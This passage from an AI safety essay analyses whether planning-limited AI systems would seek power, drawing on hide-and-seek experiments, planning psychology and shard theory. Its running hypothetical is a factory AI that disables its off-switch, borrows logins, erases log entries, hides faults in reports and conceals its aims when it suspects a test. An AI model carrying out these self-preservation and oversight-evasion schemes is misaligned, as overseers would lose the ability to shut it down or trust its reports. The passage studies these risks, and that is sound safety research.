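Byrnes has argued in an online discussion that a model-free agent can rightly be called consequentialist. If it has a long horizon and is in a situation like those it was trained on, much of its behavior looks foresighted and strategic. He thinks it really does act because of likely consequences, since its stored values are estimates, based on past experience, of what its actions eventually lead to. The agent that takes the key accepts a small loss now for a larger gain later, as a planner would.

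Byrnes's opponent in the discussion replied that an agent that relies on stored values has a set of clever rules of thumb that work in most situations, but can't work out the long-term results of a particular action in a new situation. Byrnes agreed that planning with a model may be better at anticipating consequences, especially in new circumstances. Both accept that stored values are a good substitute for foresight in familiar conditions, so their remaining disagreement is mostly about the word "consequentialist".

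An OpenAI experiment shows how much that substitute can do. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), simulated agents played hide-and-seek in an arena with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders got +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers got the opposite. No agent got a reward for touching an object. The agents were trained with an actor-critic method that used no world model and no search.

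At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to push boxes together into a shelter and lock them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to drag a ramp to the shelter and jump in. Within 10 million more, the hiders learned to take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there before building. By 380 million games, the seekers could climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter, and the hiders responded by locking every box first.

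Once the hiders had learned to lock the ramps, they were seizing resources and denying them to the seekers. They did this during an opening phase of 96 steps, when the seekers could not move and no agent earned any reward. This resembles the example of the key and the door, on a larger scale. The discount factor was 0.998, so a reward 96 steps away still counted for about 83 per cent of its full value, and the later benefit of locking a ramp could reinforce the hider's initial act of grabbing it.

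Baker and colleagues also tried a game closer to the off-switch problem. Three hiders had to protect 50 food pellets from two seekers. The hiders lost points whenever a seeker ate, and they could not move in the last 60 steps, when the seekers collected the food. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the opening phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes, which the researchers wrote was "completely surprising to us". In the plant example, this would be like locking the manager in her office before the audit.

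These strategies may not count as habits. The training method includes no planner, but the agents' networks had a memory, and nothing in the method stops such a network from learning to look ahead internally. The agents needed tens or hundreds of millions of games to learn the strategies, in a simulation where losing did no harm. The games also had to vary. When the researchers removed the walls and fixed the number and shape of the boxes, the agents learned only to run away and to use boxes as movable shields. A system that learned only on the job would never get that much practice at outwitting a manager, although one trained in simulated factories might.

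### Goals that habit selects

Ballard and colleagues tested whether a goal can itself become a habit. They give the example of someone with a habit of exercising, who will look up information about exercise and find the way to a gym. The movements differ each time and may need planning, but the person chooses the goal without deliberating.

Cushman and Morris proposed in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (2015) that the brain saves effort by choosing goals by habit and planning only how to reach them. Suppose an agent has 20 possible goals and 50 ways of pursuing each. To plan everything, it would have to evaluate 1,000 courses of action. If it looks up which goal has been most rewarding in the past and plans only for that one, it evaluates 50. Cushman and Morris tested this with a task in which people made a series of choices, and found that people combine habit and planning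 in this way without being told to.

William James described the reverse of this division of labour. In his theory, as *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control* summarises it, people deliberate only occasionally, mainly to select a habit and start it. Both arrangements can occur together. For example, someone may go for a promotion out of habit, plan how to get it, and write the application on autopilot.

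For step 2, a habitual goal is more worrying than a habitual action. Suppose the factory system has got used to seeking more access whenever a job stalls, and the administrator who normally grants it is on leave. A habit of sending her a request would fail, but a habit of pursuing access would lead the planner to look for another method. It might find one that nobody ever rewarded, such as using a supplier's login that still works. So although habits can keep a system from considering some options, a habitual goal can also prompt it to consider new ones.

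The evidence for stubborn goal habits in people is mixed. If the well-paid rule had become a full habit, participants in Ballard's experiment should have had trouble setting it aside when the symbol called for a different rule. The researchers found no reliable sign of that. *Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning* reports that people do carry over one kind of goal, avoiding punishment, from earlier trials. If engineers penalise the factory system every time the line stops, avoiding stoppages is the goal most likely to persist.

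### Planning as something people copy

Elias Schmied doubts that people have a general planner at all. In *Social agency*, which he wrote in January 2023 and published three years later, he argues that apparent long-range planning is a collection of separate routines that people pick up from those around them. He offers the slogan "Planning and reasoning is behavior, not cognition", which he admits is oversimplified.

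Schmied starts from an example by Byrnes, in which someone who wants a Swedish princess cake orders one well in advance. Byrnes treats this as planning with a world model. Schmied thinks the person has learned from others that ordering ahead is something people do. He writes that he likes cake too but has never thought of ordering food a week ahead. He also doubts that the brain could learn the link from reward, because the cake arrives a week after the order, with many other actions in between. Similarly, he thinks school-leavers look at colleges mostly because that is what people do at that age.

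If people don't plan, we need another explanation for why they so often behave as if they did. Schmied proposes cultural selection. People whose behaviour happened to serve a goal did better, others gave them status and copied them, and over thousands of years the behaviour spread. His best example is the start-up founder. The role comes with a story about pursuing a goal and a set of habits, such as working hard, pushing people and asking for help. A newcomer can adopt both without working out why they succeed.

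Most of Schmied's evidence is introspection, which is weak evidence about how a brain computes. One reader responded with an example of his own planning. To live in Britain he needed a visa, which required him to be in a certain place by a certain date, so he asked his supervisor whether he could graduate on a particular day. Schmied replied that the reader had picked up such patterns because he wanted to be the kind of person who gets things done. This may well be true, but it explains only where the pieces of the plan came from. No one else had the same deadlines, so the reader still had to fit the pieces together. Schmied accepts that people build "some version" of general planning out of social routines, and he still calls instrumental convergence a very useful concept.

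Even the moderate version supports the protective argument in some ways and weakens it in others. If long-range planning is mostly copied from other people, a brain-like AI may be much worse at it than its raw learning ability suggests. Schmied thinks copying depends on an inborn desire for other people's approval. He imagines an animal as clever as a human but with less of that desire, and guesses that it would meet its immediate needs very well but never develop general planning. A factory system rewarded only for throughput would resemble that animal.

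On the other hand, culture is full of ready-made ways to gain power. People learn to save money, cultivate allies, get promises in writing and make themselves hard to replace, and few of them worked these methods out for themselves. *Animal Cognition*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, notes that cultural traits improve as people add to them over generations, until they are beyond what any one person could invent. Someone can therefore carry out a strategy they could never have found by search. An AI that copied people could do the same, and Schmied thinks today's language models already get their ability to pursue goals by imitating human patterns of planning.

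So the protection depends on whether the AI wants to copy people. On Byrnes's account, reading about a scheme would not be enough to make the AI adopt it. But its builders may well give it human-like social drives in the hope of making it kind. If Schmied is right, the same drives would lead it to imitate successful people, including in how they acquire influence.

### Familiar situations and new ones

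Step 2 is therefore too strong. An agent's habits can include any form of power-seeking that has earned it reward or that it has learned from others. But habits can't supply a new form in a situation unlike those the agent has met.

The hide-and-seek agents had some flexibility. When Baker and colleagues added a third and fourth ramp to an arena that had always had two, the hiders did only gradually worse. But their skill at building shelters to hide in didn't help when a single agent had to build one around a cylinder, using the same kinds of boxes. Agents that had played hide-and-seek learned this task slightly more slowly than agents trained from scratch, and ended up no better at it.

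In the factory, requesting permissions is familiar, so the system could gain a lot of access by habit. Disabling the switch is new, so the system would have to find that plan by search or learn it from someone. But if the developers trained the system in millions of simulated factories and shut some of them down partway through, the switch may be as familiar to it as the ramps were to the hiders.

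## How people plan with limited computation

An agent has to search for any plan that its habits don't already include. Psychologists and computer scientists usually describe this search as exploring a tree. The present situation is the root, each possible action is a branch, and each branch leads to a new situation with branches of its own. A planner imagines following the branches, adds up the rewards it expects along each path, and takes the first action on the path with the highest total.

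With b options at each step, there are bᵈ different sequences of d steps, so the tree grows very quickly. If the factory system has ten options at every step and can evaluate 1,000 (10³) sequences before it must act, it can look three steps ahead. Looking four steps ahead would take 10,000 evaluations, and six steps would take a million. A planner that examined every sequence would therefore need as many evaluations to find a six-move scheme for the off-switch as a random agent would need attempts, although the planner would only simulate its failures instead of acting them out.

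People can do much less computation when planning than computers can. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* notes that expert players of chess and Go probably search through far fewer future positions than AI programs do. In *Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources*, people who had to pick a path across a display behaved as if they could do only a fixed number of computations per step, and those who looked further ahead reconsidered their plan less often. Most real problems are too big to search exhaustively, so people take shortcuts.

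### Stopping at a large loss

One shortcut is to prune branches from the tree. To see when people prune, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, showed 46 people six boxes on a screen. From each box, two keys led to two other boxes, always the same ones. Most moves won or lost 20 pence, one won 140 pence, and a few brought a large loss. Each round started in a random box and required a set number of moves, from two to eight, which gave 4 to 256 possible sequences.

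The large loss was 70 pence for one group, 100 for another and 140 for the third. Players in the 140 group could always avoid it without earning less, because an equally good route went around it. In the other two groups, the best route sometimes included the large loss because a big win followed it, so a player who refused to think past the loss would earn less.

Huys and colleagues fitted several models to the players' choices. The best one predicted 91 per cent of them, against 77 per cent for a model in which players examined the whole tree. It contained a chance, p, that the player stops thinking at any given move:

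value of a move = its reward + (1 − p) × value of the best continuation

Huys and colleagues estimated p, the chance that a player stops thinking further ahead, separately for large losses and for all other moves. For 40 of the 46 players, p was higher after large losses. It was about the same in all three groups, although pruning cost two of them money. The researchers conclude that people stop thinking ahead by reflex when they reach a large loss, whether or not stopping there helps them. Players weighed losses about 1.4 times as heavily as equal gains, but this was not enough to explain their choices.

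Suppose the factory system has two options in each of three shifts, which makes eight sequences. In the first shift, it can run the line as usual and earn 20, or stop the line to install a part and lose 70. If it runs the line, the most it can earn is 20 in each of the next two shifts, for a total of 60. If it installs the part, the best continuation earns 20 in the second shift and 140 in the third, for a total of 90. A planner that examines all eight sequences installs the part. A planner that stops searching a sequence when it meets a loss of 70 halves its work by dropping the four sequences that begin with the installation, but it never reaches the 140, so it runs the line as usual and ends up with 30 less.

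Pruning can have this effect even if it happens only some of the time. If the planner stops thinking at the large loss with probability p and never stops elsewhere, it values installing the part at −70 + (1 − p) × 160. This value falls below 60 once p exceeds about 19 per cent.

Smaller losses did not deter players in this way. When they could lose 20 pence now and win 140 on the next move, they did so about 90 per cent of the time. They could also accept a large loss if the sequence was short. In sequences of four or five moves, they were more likely to find the best route when the large loss came in the first half than in the second.

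### Planning a few steps and then using a cached value

A planner that can afford only three steps still has to put some value on the situation it reaches at the end of them. If it assumed that nothing happened afterwards, it would never invest in anything that took four steps to pay off. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, propose that people fill the gap with a cached value. They call the rule "plan-until-habit":

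value of an action = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏ × V(sₖ)

The planner simulates the first k steps and adds up the discounted rewards it predicts, from r₀ to rₖ₋₁. It then adds a discounted V(sₖ), the cached value of the state it expects to reach. This is pure habit if k is 0 and pure planning if k is large enough to reach the end of the task. Everyday decisions could fall anywhere in between.

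In the factory example, let k be 2 and γ be 0.9. Running the line is worth 20 + 18 + 0.81 × 20, or 54.2, if the cached value of a normal third shift is 20. Installing the part is worth −70 + 18 + 0.81 × V, where V is the cached value of a factory with the part in place. If the system has worked with such a part before and V is 140, the total is 61.4 and it installs the part. If it has never seen one and V is 0, the total is −52. The system runs the line as usual whenever V is below about 131, so it rejects the better plan if its cached value is just 7 per cent below 140.

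To test the rule, Keramati and colleagues added a stage to the two-step task. Players made two choices and ended at one of four pictures, one of which held a point. The point stayed at the same picture for about five rounds, then moved to another. As in the original task, each choice led to its usual destination 70 per cent of the time.

Suppose a player's first choice leads to its usual destination, but the second leads by an unusual route to the picture with the point. A full planner would then switch to the other first choice, because it is the better way to get back to that picture. Someone who plans one step and then relies on cached values would remember only that the middle stage had led to a reward, so they would repeat their first choice. A purely habitual player would repeat their first choice after any reward, whatever route led to it.

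Fifteen people had 2 seconds for each response, and another fifteen had 0.7 seconds. Both groups mixed full planning with plan-until-habit. The group with less time planned less fully, and models fitted to their choices gave more weight to plan-until-habit. However, the groups were small, and their use of plan-until-habit differed only after rewarded rounds, not after unrewarded ones. Pure habit was not needed to explain the first choice in either group.

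On this account, habit is part of planning, whereas in theories with an arbiter, habit and planning compete for control. Keramati and colleagues point out that the original two-step task is too short to distinguish these theories, because a player can only look ahead completely or not at all. The rule would also suit a brain-like AI, which would already have the required world model and critic.

### Leaving things out of the picture

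The size of the tree also depends on how much of the world the planner puts into it. Someone driving across town can ignore the footpaths, while someone walking needs them. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, argue that people choose a simplified picture of each problem that balances two things:

value of a picture = how well its plan works in the real world − number of details in it

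In a test of this idea, players moved a dot through mazes to a goal, past seven obstacles. A player could consider any subset of the obstacles, so there were 2⁷, or 128, possible mental pictures of each maze. Suppose a player loses one point for every move and one for every obstacle they keep in mind. If forgetting an obstacle would add four moves, keeping it in mind saves three points overall. If the obstacle is in a corner that no sensible route goes near, keeping it in mind just loses a point.

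In the first experiment, 161 people each solved twelve mazes and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. Their ratings followed the model's predictions. Because people might just notice whatever is close to their route, Ho and colleagues built other mazes in which an obstacle far from the best route determined which route was best. The model also predicted what 78 people remembered of these mazes, even after the researchers controlled for what other people remembered from only looking at the mazes or following a marked trail through them.

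Ho and colleagues' program found the best picture by planning with every possible subset of obstacles, which takes far more computation than planning once with all seven. They say it is not meant to describe how people do it. In *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) propose a method that needs less computation. Their model starts simulating with very little in its picture, checks where the simulation is heading, and adds an object when it is about to matter. It makes good predictions although it only ever includes a few of the objects.

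A brain-like AI that simplified problems in this way would leave the off-switch out of most of its planning. The switch makes no difference to clearing a jam, so including it would waste computation. But when the AI plans how to keep the line moving for a year, the switch resembles a distant obstacle that determines the best route, and people tended to take such obstacles into account. On Chen's account, the AI would consider the switch once its simulation reached the day the manager uses it.

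### When more thought is not worth it

A planner also needs to know which branches to extend and when to stop. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* (Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati, 2019) studies this problem for plan-until-habit. The general idea is that further thinking is worthwhile if it is likely to improve the decision enough to justify the extra computation.

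Suppose the factory system values two plans at 50 and 45, and another minute of thinking would reduce the value of whichever plan it chooses by 1. By thinking, it would learn that the second plan is really worth either 55 or 35, with equal probability. If the second plan is worth 55, the system switches and gains 5. Otherwise it keeps the first plan and gains nothing. The expected gain is 2.5, which is more than 1, so the system should keep thinking. If the first plan were worth 60, thinking could not change the decision and the system should stop. Whether more thinking is worthwhile therefore depends mostly on the gap between the plans and on how much the next discovery could change their estimated values.

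Psychologists have used a computer game to observe when people stop planning. A player guides a cartoon spider through a web in three moves, and each location hides a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points. Clicking on a location reveals its value but takes three seconds, so the clicks record the player's thinking. Over 25 rounds, 95 players earned on average 0.92 points a round less than the best possible player would have with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 more than random clicking would have earned. They tended to stop clicking when one route looked good and was well ahead of the next best, though they gave the gap too little weight. About four in five of their clicks continued a route that looked best so far.

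This habit of following the most promising route would miss a good plan that starts badly. But players changed their method when the game changed. In another version, early stops added or subtracted only 1 point, while the last stop on each route added 20 or subtracted 40. Players then continued past small losses to find out what was at the end. In a further version, the large amounts were again at the end, but players could click on stops in any order. Most began at the end and worked backwards. They had been told where the large amounts could be and had some practice, which people often lack when making everyday decisions.

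*Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* reports that people adjust how far ahead they plan to suit the problem, and *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess* reports that players spent longer on a move when further thought was worth more. This is evidence against treating human search depth as a fixed limit. An AI system running a factory would have reason to search further ahead if it learned that the largest payoffs come late.

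### Searching for a way to gain power

These shortcuts work badly for plans that make things worse at first, take many steps and end in an unfamiliar situation. Many ways of gaining power are like this, including the scheme for the off-switch. If logging in to the safety computer and testing the change count as moves, that scheme takes six moves, twice as many as the factory system can search ahead.

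After those six moves, the line runs exactly as it did before. The benefit comes later, so the system has to rely on its cached value for a factory that nobody can turn off. If the system has never been turned off, its critic has not learned from experience that a working switch is a risk. The critic would then value the factory equally with or without a working switch. Carrying out the plan would look like a loss of 20, so the system would reject the plan even if its search found it.

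An unfamiliar state can also look better than it is. If reward has usually followed wider access, a neural-network critic may value control of the switch highly, just as it might value a key in a new room. Huys and colleagues found something similar in people. In their game, one box often led to the big win, but moving to it cost 20 pence. With only one move left, players could no longer collect the win and would have gained 20 pence by going elsewhere, but they still moved to that box about 40 per cent of the time.

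The early loss is probably the weakest of the three obstacles. People readily accepted a loss of 20 pence for a gain of 140, and reading access logs for an hour takes a computer little effort. People tend to stop thinking a plan through when they reach a large loss, particularly one several moves into a long sequence. In the plan for the switch, the most obvious large loss would come in the middle, if the manager caught the system using somebody else's code. If a brain-like AI prunes as people do, the risk of being caught may protect the switch better than the effort needed to reach it.

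Some ways of gaining power take little planning. Asking for wider access takes one step, requires no sacrifice and leads to a state the system knows well. A planner that can look only three steps ahead can easily find that option, or the option of ordering more spare parts than it needs. Limited search therefore makes elaborate schemes less likely, but does less to prevent a system from steadily accumulating small advantages.

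### Steps that cover years

The number of sequences, bᵈ, does not depend on how long each step takes. In Huys's game, a step was a single key press. A person deciding what to do with their life might compare founding a company with going to medical school, each a single step that takes years. Looking three such steps ahead may mean planning for a decade or more, but it takes no more computation than looking three key presses ahead.

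Planning at several levels like this is called hierarchical planning, and it greatly reduces the computation needed. With ten options for each of nine small moves, there are a billion possible sequences. If the planner first picks three intermediate goals, with ten candidates for each, and then plans three small moves to reach each goal, the first stage takes 1,000 evaluations and the second takes 3 × 1,000, for a total of 4,000. The planner may miss the best plan if it doesn't pass through any of the candidate goals, but it can now look nine moves ahead.

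In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023) tested 806 people on 30 networks of connected points. They argue that people choose intermediate goals that reduce the computation needed for planning without making the result much worse. *Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning* describes an earlier experiment with a maze made up of clusters. When two routes were equally long, people preferred the one that crossed between clusters less often. *Learning to Decompose: Human-Like Subgoal Preferences Emerge in Neural Networks Learning Graph Traversal* reports that neural networks trained to find their way around networks of connected points come to prefer intermediate goals like those that people choose.

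Longer steps also help with accuracy, because a plan then depends on fewer predictions. If a world model predicts each small move correctly 95 per cent of the time, it will get nine in a row right only about 63 per cent of the time. If three long steps covered the same ground with the same reliability, all three would be right about 86 per cent of the time. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, gives this as a reason to plan with models of extended behaviour. But long steps may be harder to predict. People can predict the result of a key press far more confidently than the result of founding a company.

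Recent attempts to build such planners show that the advantage is hard to get. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested a planner that used a learned world model to push a block into place on a simulated table. Without intermediate goals, it succeeded 94 per cent of the time when the goal was 25 time steps away, 52.7 per cent at 50 steps and 18 per cent at 75. The researchers then added a second level that planned intermediate goals. This simple version made planning worse before it made it better, and it did not solve the problem. They then looked for the causes and changed how the two levels planned. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) had more success, and found that an intermediate goal helps only if the lower level can reach it. In one maze, performance improved when the intermediate goals in training were 12 time steps apart instead of 6.

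Planning in long steps makes it easier to look far ahead, but the planner has to know which long steps exist, roughly what they lead to, and whether it can carry them out. People get much of this knowledge from others. A brain-like AI could get it by reading, though it would have to learn which steps it is able to carry out.

A long step can also hide a loss that would have made a planner stop searching. In the three-shift example, installing the part began with a loss of 70, so a planner that pruned at large losses never found the later gain of 140. If the system instead treats upgrading the line as a single step, and has learned that upgrades earn 90 over three shifts, it encounters no large loss that would make it stop.

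The same thing could happen with the off-switch. If the factory system has often obtained administrator access to other machines, it may treat finding the right person, making the request and logging in as a single step. It could then disable the switch in three steps, by getting access to the safety computer, changing the setting and removing the entry from the log. With ten options at each step, there are 1,000 possible sequences, which is as many as the system can evaluate. It would still choose this plan only if its critic put a higher value on a line that nobody can stop.

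## Plans that are never considered

An AI system in a factory might never touch its off-switch for any of three reasons. Finding a plan to disable the switch may take more search than the system can do. It may be able to find a plan but never think to look for one. Or it may have found a plan and rejected it because the plan would damage something it values. In all three cases the switch keeps working and the engineers notice nothing. More computing power could let the system find a plan in the first case, and a chance remark about the switch could prompt it to look for one in the second, but neither would make it accept the plan it rejected in the third.

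### Offering the plan ready-made

The engineers can learn whether the system objected to the plan or never thought of it by giving it the plan. Suppose they put it in charge of a simulated factory and write three steps into the maintenance notes it reads every morning: get access to the safety computer, change the setting, and remove the entry from the log. If the system follows them, it had no objection to the plan and hadn't thought of it.

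If the engineers give the system the full plan, they can't tell whether it was unable to find the steps or never looked for them. They could find out by giving it only a hint, that the safety computer controls the switch, and leaving it to work out the rest.

| Why the system left the switch alone | What it does after a hint | What it does with the full plan |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot find the plan | Carries on as before | Follows it |
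| It never considers the plan | Works out the steps and follows them | Follows it |
| It considers the plan and does not want it | Carries on as before | Declines |

A refusal is harder to interpret than an acceptance. A system that has never been turned off may decline the plan because it doesn't know what the plan is worth, so the engineers should also tell it the odds of being turned off. If there is 1 chance in 200 each week that the manager turns it off for good, the system can expect to lose about 12 per cent of its running time over a year. If it then acts on the plan, it had left the switch alone only because it didn't know this.

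The system might also decline because it suspects a test, and in the table it would then look like a system that doesn't want the plan. Byrnes compares such a system to people plotting a coup, who stay obedient until they can do something irreversible (comments below *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, 2025). Concealment is less of a problem with a system that looks only a few steps ahead, since hiding an aim for months also takes planning.

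### Overlooking something useful

Carlsmith takes seriously the hope that training could produce a system that never considers seeking power. He imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends electricity only to town A during certain storms. It might plan cleverly to keep town A supplied without ever considering breaking into other computers to get more processing power. Developers will presumably punish any power-seeking they see, which could reinforce habits of thought that steer the system's search away from such plans, even if its other faults remain. If such habits proved easy to instill, Carlsmith writes, it would be great news for safety.

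Carlsmith doubts that it would be easy. By assumption, the system has a broad and accurate model of the world, which it uses to plan everything else. The model is good enough to show that more computing power would help town A. So whenever power would be useful, the system's planning has to skip over a fact that it is well placed to notice. To him this sounds like "a delicate dance". Ordinary pruning is simpler, because it saves computation by dropping branches that look bad. Here the system has to drop branches that look good by its own standards, and only those that involve power, while it searches everything around them.

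Ben Garfinkel, another researcher, offered Carlsmith a possible human parallel. People rarely consider murder, perhaps because their upbringing has successfully reinforced the rule against it. Carlsmith answers that murder hardly ever serves people's aims, because most people think it is wrong and it causes the killer many other problems. Leaving it out of their planning therefore saves effort without making their plans worse. He expects that people without scruples in a violent and lawless place, where killing often served their aims, would consider it much more.

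By this reasoning, the factory system's habit of ignoring the switch could last if the engineers caught and reversed every attempt to disable it, because the system would lose nothing by ignoring it and would save effort. If an attempt would succeed, the system loses 12 per cent of its running time by ignoring the switch. A system that looks for the causes of lost output would then repeatedly come close to considering the plan it is supposed to overlook, which is to disable the switch.

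Carlsmith also discusses the objection that people plan strategically but mostly don't hunger for power. He replies that this depends on what they would have to give up to get it. For most people, devoting their life to founding a billion-dollar company makes little sense because the likely return is too low, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. The cheque is like the plan in the maintenance notes, because someone who never went looking for a fortune takes one when it is on offer. The example doesn't cover harmful plans, since picking up the cheque harms nobody. Thorstad, for instance, would refuse to rob a bank even if his escape were guaranteed.

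Not considering a plan can be hard to distinguish from not wanting it. Carlsmith notes that if a system consistently rules out certain plans, avoiding them may be best described as one of its objectives. He also cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, who thinks developers should aim for systems that never search for ways to kill people, rather than rely on the search finding none. Such a system would be safer than one that merely searches too shallowly to find a way, but no one knows how to build it.

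### What comes to mind in people

Psychologists have some evidence that morality limits which options people think of, as well as which they choose. In *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible*, Phillips and Cushman (2017) asked people whether various events, including immoral and irrational acts, were possible. When people had to answer quickly, they more often called the immoral acts impossible and, to a lesser extent, the irrational ones too.

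In a post on the blog Imperfect Cognitions (2017), the researchers report similar results when they replaced "possible" with "could", "might" or "may". They also studied judgements that depend on which alternatives a person sees, such as whether somebody was forced to act. Suppose a clerk with no money walks ten miles to work. Someone who doesn't count sneaking onto the train as an option will say that he was forced to walk. Such judgements followed people's quick, default idea of what is possible rather than the one they reached on reflection.

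*The moral landscape of war* (Watkins and Brandt, 2019), a registered report by another team, again found that people's first idea of what is possible leaves out immoral acts. In a registered report, a journal reviews the methods before the researchers collect the data. The strength of the effect depended on how immoral the act was, for example whether it was killing a person or torturing a child. The researchers also expected the effect to change in wartime, when soldiers may kill enemy fighters but not civilians. The war setting did not have the influence they expected. This hints that the filter is fairly crude and doesn't readily adjust when the rules change.

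In TheScienceBreaker's *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*, Phillips describes ignoring immoral and irrational actions as a useful shortcut. A person could do endlessly many things in any situation, and these actions will seldom solve the problem, so ignoring them speeds up the search and rarely rules out a useful option. This is close to Carlsmith's explanation of why people don't consider murder. Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019), in *How we know what not to think*, reviewed research across the cognitive sciences and found that, more broadly, people by default consider actions that are both likely to occur and generally valuable. Flores-Kanter (2020), in a commentary with the same title, thinks the account should also include the effect of people's feelings.

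A brain-like AI might use the same shortcut with different results, because "generally valuable" would mean valuable by its own critic's estimates. If a factory system were trained only for throughput, and wider access had helped with hundreds of stalled jobs, requests for access would be among the first options it considered. The shortcut that keeps people from thinking of theft could therefore lead the system to consider power-seeking early. Engineers could prevent that only by penalizing such actions during training, so that the critic learned to value them less.

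The experiments also measured quick reactions to events the researchers described, not what people come up with when they have days to solve a problem, and the bias shrinks when people reflect. People have no trouble thinking about immoral acts that somebody else might commit. Reuell's *The Impossibility of Immorality* quotes Phillips as saying that people seem to have a second way of representing possibilities, which they use for other people's behaviour, and that it would be "a terrible idea" never to consider that anything bad could happen to you. The factory system would need that ability too. If it has to guard the plant against intruders, it must be able to work out how an intruder would steal an access code. It would then have most of a plan for stealing the code, and would only have to consider doing so itself.

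### Whether learned avoidance can last

Two AI safety researchers, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, have a theory of human values under which such gaps could be stable. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of a friend's smile, which triggers a reward in the brain. Learning then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. After many such events, the person has an influence on their decisions that becomes active in the right context. Pope and Turner call this influence a shard. Shards combine by "bidding" for plans. For example, when a child's juice shard is active, it bids for plans that the child expects to lead to juice.

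Unlike in a habit of pressing a lever, learning here acts on thoughts, and planning consists of thoughts. So reward and punishment could change which plans an agent comes up with, as well as which it picks. Suppose the factory system thinks of borrowing someone's login in 1 of every 10 stalled jobs. Each time, the engineers notice and penalise it, and each penalty halves the chance of the thought. After ten penalties the system has the thought about once in 10,000 stalled jobs, so it has almost no chance to discover that borrowing a login would work.

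This gives a possible answer to Carlsmith. Nothing prompts the system to recall dangerous facts, so it doesn't have to watch for them and avoid them. People also know many facts that they never put together. The answer is plausible if the system's planning starts from narrow questions, such as how to clear this jam. It is weaker if the system ever considers what would most increase output over the year, because a thorough search leads to the switch. How often the rare thought would still occur, given enough computing, is a separate question.

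Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, doubts that shards would survive in a more capable system. Responding to a proposal by Turner for training an AI to care about diamonds, he argues that training only on diamonds yields an unintelligent robot that steers towards diamonds. To make it clever, the developers must put it in situations where it needs to think, and the rewards there strengthen other aims, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Such rewards would also weaken a system's learned avoidance of certain plans. For example, a factory system rewarded for finding the hidden causes of stoppages would learn to explore options that its engineers hope it will never consider.

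His other main argument is about reflection. Many human values become active only in a narrow range of situations. He suggests that most people care about others too much to kill a hundred thousand of them one after another, yet a person can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency might decide to care about distant strangers too, or to care no more about the people in front of them than about people in an abstract scenario. Soares thinks the outcome is very sensitive to how the mind resolves its conflicts, and that the stronger impulse won't necessarily win. So a system that recoils from typing in the manager's code might not recoil from a proposal to "consolidate access rights", even if the result is the same. Soares presents all this as a brief sketch of his beliefs and doesn't demonstrate it. Shard theory doesn't settle the matter either. A reader who thought it was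 broadly right still asked for a mathematical version that would make specific predictions. Without one, nobody can calculate how strong an aversion must be to persist when the wording changes.

Engineers can also penalise only the power-seeking they can see. One AI system that learned a grasping task from human ratings positioned its hand so that it only appeared to the raters to be holding the object. Similarly, penalties for visible power-seeking could make an AI less likely to think of borrowing a login or, just as easily, less likely to think of borrowing one where somebody will notice. Defenders of shard theory reply that developers have far more control over an AI's rewards than anybody has over a person's. One reader added that the rewards should depend on the system's reasons as well as its behaviour, which would require some way to find out what those reasons are.

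### Blocked plans that come back

Yudkowsky has a general argument that forbidding particular plans will not work. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, sets it out. An agent has a way of scoring plans, U, and its best plan X is one that people dislike. They add a penalty P that covers X:

new U = U + P

The agent now looks for the best plan under the new score. Whatever made X score highly is still there, so the next choice is likely to be a plan very similar to X that narrowly avoids the penalty. In the entry's main example, an AI that aims at human happiness plans to give people heroin. The programmers forbid that, and as the AI improves it moves on to cocaine, then to paying humans to administer heroin, and then to an advertising campaign that persuades people to take heroin voluntarily.

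The factory system shows why this happens. Suppose it scores plans by the number of weeks it expects to run in the coming year. If it just does its job, it has a 1 in 200 chance each week of being turned off for good, so it expects to run for 45.7 weeks. Whenever the engineers discover the system's highest-scoring plan, they add a penalty large enough to rule that plan out. The effort of carrying out each plan is small enough to ignore.

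| Best remaining plan | Expected weeks of running | What the engineers then penalise |
|---|---|---|
| Change the switch's setting | 52 | Changing the setting |
| Cancel the manager's login to the safety computer | 52 | Changing anybody's access |
| Hide faults in its reports, so that the weekly chance of a shutdown falls to 1 in 1,000 | 50.6 | False reports |
| Keep the only usable copy of the production records, so that the chance falls to 1 in 500 | 49.3 | Keeping records from staff |

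After four penalties, the system still has plans that beat doing its job. Each new plan is nearly as good as the last because it also makes a shutdown less likely, and the engineers have penalised particular methods without removing that advantage. The plans also become harder to tell from ordinary business, since many employees become hard to replace without anyone calling it misconduct.

If training removed every thought of the switch and its codes, the system would never consider the plans in the first two rows. It would be no less likely to find the last two, because it has to think about reports and production records every day. It could come across those plans while looking for ways to avoid interruptions, without ever thinking about being turned off.

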